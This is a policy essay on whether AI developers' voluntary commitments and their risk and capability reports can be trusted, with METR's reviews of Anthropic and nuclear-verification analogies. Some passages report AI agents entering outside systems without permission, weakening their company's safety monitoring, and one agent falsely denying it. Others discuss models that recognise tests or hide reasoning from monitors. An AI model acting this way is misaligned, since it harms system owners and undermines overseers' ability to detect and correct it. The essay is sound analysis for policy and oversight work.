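A company can change a framework it wrote itself. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with regular access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic listed the change in its policy's public history. When the model was released, critics also accused Anthropic of dropping its 2023 promise to define the fourth level first.

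Anthropic replied that it had replaced the September 2023 policy in October 2024. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of lying, but it is less reassuring to someone who had relied on the promise to define the next level in advance, which was meant to prevent the company from deciding under commercial pressure. The promise also lasted only 13 months, which is short for a commitment about a danger that might be years away.

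In April 2025, OpenAI instead wrote an exception into its framework that allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It committed instead to regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is another example of the assurance problem, which led Anthropic to drop a promise it had made when it was still far from having to decide whether to stop training.

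The frameworks are still useful, because a company that changes its policy openly and explains why gives others a chance to object and adjust their plans. But other developers and governments can't safely rely on the policy to predict what the company will do in two years. They can reasonably expect the company to follow the current version and to announce any change before acting on it. A change made in the week the old rule would have applied deserves more suspicion than one made long before.

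### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries tried to make company reports easier to compare. In October 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima Process, they agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme based on the code. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had pledged to take part.

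A company answers seven groups of questions. They cover how it identifies and tests for risks, how it manages those risks and secures its systems, and what it publishes about its models. They also cover internal governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and work for the public good. The company attests that its answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them without certifying their accuracy. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including some whose work is far from frontier AI. In May 2026 the OECD issued version 2.0 of the framework.

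This scheme resembles the yearly exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention, with the important improvement that anybody can read the reports. Its weakness is that the Hiroshima questions are mainly about how a company does something, and a company can describe a process accurately without revealing what happened when it last used that process. For example, a developer can explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without saying whether it has found one. The biological forms mostly avoid this problem because they cover things like the location of a laboratory, which a reader can look for.

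### Testing before release

The US government also evaluates some models itself. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give model access to a Commerce Department institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Of the 16 White House signatories, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with sharing non-public information with the government. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

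That is a decent record for a voluntary arrangement. It is also a stronger sign of cooperation than a policy document, because the developer gives up some control over the test. But the public can't tell from the number of evaluations what CAISI found or whether a developer changed a model as a result.

President Trump's order of June 2026 invited developers to submit models for vetting before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* explains that the order asked officials to spend two months drawing up a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models to cover. Anthropic welcomed the order as an important step. The order uses the word "voluntary" twice, in its main operative provisions, and disclaims any licensing scheme. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order could hardly have imposed one, since it cites no statute that would let the president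 require permission for a release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as a victory for those in the administration who want AI to advance quickly.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. Under the letter, Anthropic needed an export licence to make either model available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, and it withdrew both. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

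Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company objected to making such vetting permanent but accepted it for this release, which it saw as the best way to get to a wider one. The restriction lasted two weeks.

People who disagree about most AI policy thought the order had stopped being voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes this view, and its author had already called the order a disguised licensing system when Trump signed it. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

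They are probably right about the effect, but Anthropic can't have been punished for refusing to join the testing framework. The framework did not exist yet, and the Commerce Department acted under export-control law, not the June order. Still, every developer could see that officials were able to stop a model with a letter. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

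The government finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether a developer that joined could share a model with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The sharing question matters to the European agencies that spent months trying to get access to Mythos.

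De Mooy accepts that governments may need to review such models before release, but she objects to the secrecy. Export rules for encryption have long included public thresholds, such as key length, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. A public threshold for hacking ability would let a developer know whether it had to submit a model, and let everyone else notice if it failed to do so.

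Government pressure also makes compliance harder to interpret. If a developer submits a model freely, rivals and the public learn something about how it behaves when it has a choice. If it submits one because it fears a letter from the Commerce Department, they learn mainly that the threat worked, and they should expect it to cooperate for about as long as the threat lasts.

### The accord of September 2026

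The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Each signatory promises "robust internal controls" over its models during training and use, particularly for hacking, biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an outside auditor both check whether these controls are "operating as intended", and a board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

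Most of the accord is about procedure, but the companies also promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this means a company would break the accord if one of its models did so even once, however good the company's controls were. Anthropic had already reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The companies may have meant only that they would try to prevent such incidents, but the accord doesn't make this clear.

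The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, as PYMNTS reported. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company chooses its own auditor, who checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so an auditor could honestly approve weak controls.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new developer reached the frontier and declined to join. A court might treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, but that could take years.

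The same think tank broadly likes the accord but worries about how the government might use it. The text doesn't specify the penalties for breaking a commitment or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. After the events of June, a signatory has to consider that the penalty might be another export-control letter.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had agreed to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a good argument for the board committee, since managers can ignore an internal team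 even when it does its job perfectly. Whether the committee would hear about such a warning depends on who writes the reports it receives.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. The companies now include SpaceX, which owns xAI.

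| Date | What each company promised | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only from the company, unless staff speak publicly |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor could confirm it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The plan should be public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them or lets the auditor do so |
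| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Only if the company or a board member reports it |

The dates are an improvement, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January does not depend on what "robust" means. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due. The commitment on board meetings is also weaker than the others. In the White House wording quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet, so a company that misses the date can still claim to have kept the commitment.

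Judging by the earlier record, most of the companies will probably announce an auditor and publish a plan on time, because these steps take little effort and a failure would be obvious, as with the Seoul frameworks. The record on the White House commitments gives less reason for confidence about anything nobody has to publish, such as the auditor's findings.

### Incidents that others learn about late

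Some of the organisations that AI models broke into in the summer of 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS. In those cases, the developer disclosed the incident even though it would have been easier to hide. This partly resolves the doubt about whether developers would voluntarily report an incident that no victim had noticed.

OpenAI later published more. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. Four days later it described two other cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. Such an admission is embarrassing for a company, which is a reason to take the disclosures seriously. But any incident report is limited by what the developer detects,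 and developers detect most incidents through the same kind of monitoring that these agents had weakened.

Late disclosure of incidents has been a bigger problem than failure to disclose them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay doesn't by itself show that OpenAI withheld the news, since the company may not have discovered the breach straight away. Either explanation would worry a government that wants to fix the vulnerability and find out whether anyone copied patients' records.

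It is unclear which promise, if any, OpenAI broke. In 2023 it had agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments about safety risks and dangerous capabilities, but that wording sets no deadline and doesn't require companies to warn victims. The September accord commits companies to identify and resolve problems promptly, but it came three months after the breach and doesn't require them to tell the people affected. No company had promised Australians a call within days, though they might reasonably have expected one.

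Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded after the summer's escapes that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory incident reports, with investigators who can follow up the serious ones. The figures from California support the call for investigators in particular. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, but it told the state's attorney general of more than 80 losses of control during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the 80 may have been harmless, but only someone with access to OpenAI's records could find out.

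## How accurate are developers' reports of capability?

Checking whether a capability report is accurate requires access to the evidence behind it, which outsiders have seldom had. The best cases come from 2026, when Anthropic let METR compare two of its risk reports with internal information. Both comparisons were about how far Claude models could do, or speed up, AI research. Rivals and governments have good reason to want this capability reported accurately, because a developer whose models do much of its research might improve them faster than it can make them safe.

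An inaccurate report may contain false statements, which the company knows are untrue, or honest errors, which it believes. It may also give a favourable reading, in which every sentence is defensible but the wording or choice of evidence makes a model look safer than the full record would. Laws against false statements do little about favourable readings.

### The survey behind the February report

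In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It treated AI research, the field it knows best, as an early sign of what a model could do in other sciences, and argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of independent work were no longer informative because the model scored near the top, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

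METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, accepts the conclusion that the risk is very low but finds the evidence inadequate. The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported a unanimous result, even though the risk would have been far from very low.

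Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of these conversations. Anthropic did not contact employees who had initially chosen the reassuring answer, so the follow-up could not catch anyone who had chosen it because they misread the question.

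Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

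The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the danger level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had its own reason to distrust surveys like this, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

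METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but models could greatly speed up AI progress without it. For example, models might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction.

METR accepted the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a field of science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6 but had not shown it, and the same survey might have missed a model that could do the work.

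I see no sign of lying here. METR found Anthropic's public summaries generally consistent with the private material, and it learned about the missing answer from Anthropic. It also updated its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the passage. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had found the evidence generally clear in another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The survey is better described as a favourable reading, because the choice of answers, the follow-up and the counting all tended to make the model look less capable.

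### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, says the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

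The factor of two was important because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. The company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, explains Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

METR compared Anthropic's public report with a private version and other internal data. In November it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, Rodriguez reports.

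Anthropic's statement was literally consistent with METR's figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "less than a factor of 2" could equally describe 1.2, which would worry a reader much less. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If Anthropic had a similar figure in August, it could have said that it was at or near its threshold and couldn't tell which side it was on. This is the clearest favourable reading in either report.

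In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. The company raised its rating of the related chemical and biological risk, though not above "low". An outside test might have exposed the gap sooner.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes of having expected mistakes at least this bad, but not having expected Anthropic to disclose them all. The disclosure improved thezvi's opinion of the company, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR partly tested that assumption in its review, and found that the public version left out something important about the pace of research.

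### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November. METR staff had worked with Anthropic's data between 12 August and 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing use, staff numbers, internal surveys and figures on code output, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the test scores.

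Anthropic combines those scores into a single number using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI. A plain average would mislead, because some tests are harder than others and not every model takes every test. The index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers, as described by hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is:

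expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Finding the values that best fit all the scores at once puts old and new models on the same scale, even if they never took the same test.

METR then divided the index's rate of increase after October 2025 by its rate before. The estimated ratio was 1.9, equivalent to going from 10 points a year to 19, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the whole interval is well above 1, the acceleration is unlikely to be just noise in the scores. But the interval includes 2, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

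From all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, also very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

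That percentage can affect whether Anthropic appears to have reached its threshold. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. Someone who counts only AI's contribution could then say that Anthropic was still just below the threshold, while someone who counts the whole increase would say that Anthropic had reached it.

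Anthropic had published lower estimates of the speed-up that autumn, of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that, using only the released models, one can argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A developer can therefore understate its rate of progress even if it calculates honestly from the models the public knows about.

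In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model gave far higher figures, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Suppose half the time needed to build a new model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on experiments and training runs that it can't speed up. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, so the company moves only about 1.8 times as fast. METR had been equally sceptical of the February survey, which made Claude look weak.

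| What the figure describes | Speed-up | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity, by their own account, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic employees |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Output per researcher, inferred from the code figure | More than 2 times | Kwa (2026), a METR researcher |
| Progress on tests, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
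| Progress on well-specified tasks, from all the evidence | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR |
| Progress on tests, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Progress on tests, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 times | Toby Ord, a philosopher |

Kwa made that estimate in July, a month before the risk report, from a number Anthropic had published. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the estimate. Still, an attentive reader could have suspected a large speed-up before the risk report came out. A company also has a lot of freedom in choosing which of these figures to report, since it could honestly say it was anywhere from 1.5 to 12 times faster.

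### Doubts about the estimate

Ord's lower figure comes from a different reading of the same scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A line drawn through that jump is steeper than the underlying trend. Rodriguez reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who points out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left in. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the finding more seriously, but the public can't check whether that evidence rebuts Ord's argument.

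METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and almost every version gave a result of around two. So the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice. These checks only partly answer Ord's objection, which is about what caused the jump and whether it will continue.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The index also covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned "messy" work may not have sped up as much.

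The estimate may also be too low. Rodriguez notes that models' scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index built from such tests can miss that kind of change. If Ord is right, however, Anthropic's August statement was a fair description as well as literally true. I think METR's reading is more likely to be correct because its staff saw far more of the evidence, though its team disagreed about parts of it.

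### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. He doesn't respond to METR's criticism of the August report in the statement, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy.

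Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had done so. Anthropic had made the filing public on 26 October and first amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

Anthropic's policy applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In the filing, Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore accept the threshold without withdrawing what it had written in August. It did not say that METR's measurement had changed its mind.

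It is sensible to base a safety rule on what a company expects its models to be able to do, because protecting a model from the best-equipped attackers takes time, and a company that waited for proof would start too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and no public evidence shows when Anthropic first made this one. If Anthropic already expected in August to cross the threshold soon, its statement that it hadn't yet crossed it addressed only half of the test in its own policy.

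The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the decision. METR's finding had been public for five days, and a company selling shares takes a legal risk if it leaves something important out of its filing. Anthropic may also have decided on its own, since McCandlish had said a review was under way. Investors may have liked the news, because they tend to value a company that makes two years of progress in one. A developer may want to seem cautious to regulators but also to show shareholders fast progress, so it doesn't always gain by understating what its models can do.

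Rodriguez points out that Anthropic didn't say in the filing what it would do about crossing the threshold, only that it was evaluating the implications. The declaration is useful to other developers and governments mainly if Anthropic puts the promised security in place, and they can't confirm that from a filing.

Neither of METR's comparisons revealed a statement that Anthropic evidently knew to be false, but they did reveal a tendency to make its models look less capable. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no, left out "modest" when it summarised the survey question, and described a figure close to 2 as less than 2. If such slips were independent and equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the reassuring direction by chance one time in eight. The evidence of bias is weaker than that, because two of the slips come from the same survey and METR was looking for understated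 risk. It also comes from one company that volunteered for the comparison, and a developer with something worse to hide would be less likely to volunteer.

### Log-perplexity as a common measure

Readers would struggle to compare even accurate reports, because each developer chooses its own tests. On 22 November, OpenAI proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure, as part of its call for common limits on development, and published its own record.

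A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the right token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The loss is 0 if p is 100%, 0.69 if p is 50%, and 2.30 if p is 10%. Log-perplexity is the average loss over the whole test text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−average loss) gives a typical probability for the right token.

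| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, which OpenAI doesn't name | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably "transformative" |

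The change from 40% to 47% looks small compared with the change in ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which value. A government can therefore treat a loss figure as a sign that new abilities may be coming, but can't use it to predict which ones.

OpenAI measured these values on a fixed sample of its own private code that it had kept out of training, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, as they might have with public tests. But nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. The sample is also small, according to thezvi, and Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

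Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their log-perplexities hard to compare. Suppose that, on the same text, one company's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average three characters, and another's has 0.90 with tokens that average four. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher log-perplexity, because its loss per character is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225, while the first model's is 0.80 / 3 = 0.267.

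The same problem can affect comparisons within one company. OpenAI changed how its models divide text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. Reporting loss per character would correct for it, but not for differences in the code each company tests on. Some code is more predictable, and a model does better on a style it saw often in training. Microsoft's AI chief said more generally that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki accepts this, but thinks developers could find a way to compare their models if they agreed to be open about them.

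A given improvement in loss is also hard to interpret. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the fall removed only a quarter. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence, so a limit that looks only slightly looser could allow a much more capable model.

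### A limit that stops the wrong model

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve and an argument against relying on the measure. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as reported by IT之家, shows what a limit on loss would do:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index (higher is better) | Would a limit at 0.88 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | No |
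| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88 until they had better safeguards, they would have had to stop at GPT-4.5, but o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index, would have passed. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index.

The gap arises because loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not reinforcement learning, the later trial-and-error stage. Kaplan found the same gap in Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to thezvi, loss also barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

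Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss could make AI less safe. Developers required to keep loss above a set number would have a reason to manipulate it, and could easily comply by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning problems are badly designed, a model can learn to get a high score instead of doing what its developer wanted. Anthropic's larger models have also tended to score lower, which is better, on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of its recent models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that newer models are more likely to notice that they are being tested, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

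OpenAI had anticipated some of this. Pachocki's statement lists the measure's weaknesses, including that it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and proposes limits based on log-perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's comparison shows that a limit based on loss alone would fail. OpenAI hadn't quite proposed that, but the comparison also shows that its limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

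The two companies are partly worried about different things. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for, and that later training mostly brings them out. On this view, GPT-4.5 was a better starting point than GPT-4o, and might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same later training. A limit on loss would apply before anyone knew what the model could do. It would also remain meaningful when benchmarks became too easy, as they repeatedly have. He is particularly concerned that AI could make rapid discoveries in pretraining, as it has in mathematics, perhaps as early as 2027.

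Kaplan is more concerned with what a finished model can do. He would have developers test a model after all training is complete, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, measure how much AI is speeding up research, and let auditors work inside the company. He would also have them wait before using a new model to build its successor. He concedes part of OpenAI's case, since a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, where monitors that read its written reasoning won't detect it. But he thinks developers can manage this by making the monitoring models stronger too.

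I find Kaplan's evidence against using loss as the main limit persuasive, but I think Pachocki's argument is a good reason to report it anyway. Other developers could infer from a sudden fall in loss that a rival's next model might surprise them, even if they couldn't say how. Kaplan's preferred approach has a similar trust problem, because Anthropic's version of the capability index relies mostly on internal tests and its scores aren't comparable with public ones. A rival would have to trust Anthropic's figure of 149 for o3, just as it has to trust OpenAI's figure of 0.902.

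## What outsiders can check

Some people who don't take self-reports on trust still value them, mainly because a report commits its author to details that others can then test. If a government says that it has 20,000 AI chips at a named site, an inspector can go there and count them, whereas a statement that its AI programme is peaceful gives the inspector nothing to look for.

In the earlier example, a reader thought a rival was 70% likely to be complying, and the rival's report didn't change that estimate because every violator would send the same report. Suppose instead that inspectors catch half of all false reports and never reject an honest one. Once a report passes inspection, the probability of compliance rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 82%, the same as if there were no inspections but half of violators refused to send a false report.

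### How nuclear inspectors use declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked states' self-reports for decades. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, and must declare its nuclear material to the agency. Each plant keeps accounts of what it receives, uses and ships. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

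Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they found. A plant that began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg should have 110 kg. If they find 109 kg, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, but the operator has to explain it. The agency assumes that about 8 kg is enough for a bomb, so a gap of that size every year would be alarming.

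In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Samples from the plant showed it had done so more than once. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two other sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors never found out how much plutonium it had, but they knew within a year that its declaration was false. The Soviet reports on biology went unchallenged for longer, partly because nobody had a right to take samples.

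Checking what a state has declared doesn't reveal what it left out. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings at a site they regularly visited, even though the material it had declared was in order. In 1997 the agency therefore introduced an additional, voluntary agreement. States that accept it must declare more, including some research and equipment manufacturing, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The agency also looks for undeclared work in satellite images, trade records and information from other governments.

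*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments would require their own companies to report large training runs, and the agency would check the national systems. In one respect, AI may suit this model better than nuclear technology does, because fewer companies make the key inputs. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips can each be done by only one to three companies.

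States that stayed out of Belfield's scheme could not import the best chips. This would put more pressure on a country that depends on imports than on one that makes its own. Brundage notes that China is trying to become independent of the global chip supply chain, partly because other countries have been cutting it off.

### Checking chips and training runs

Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips. Inspectors could do this now if governments let them in. Servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 km away. A chip can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in its place.

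Inspectors must also find out what the chips have been doing. The operator can keep a log of every job, and inspectors can check the log and add up the computing. Suppose a state declares a site with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so assume they achieve 40% of that. In 60 days, or about 5.18 million seconds, the site performs:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

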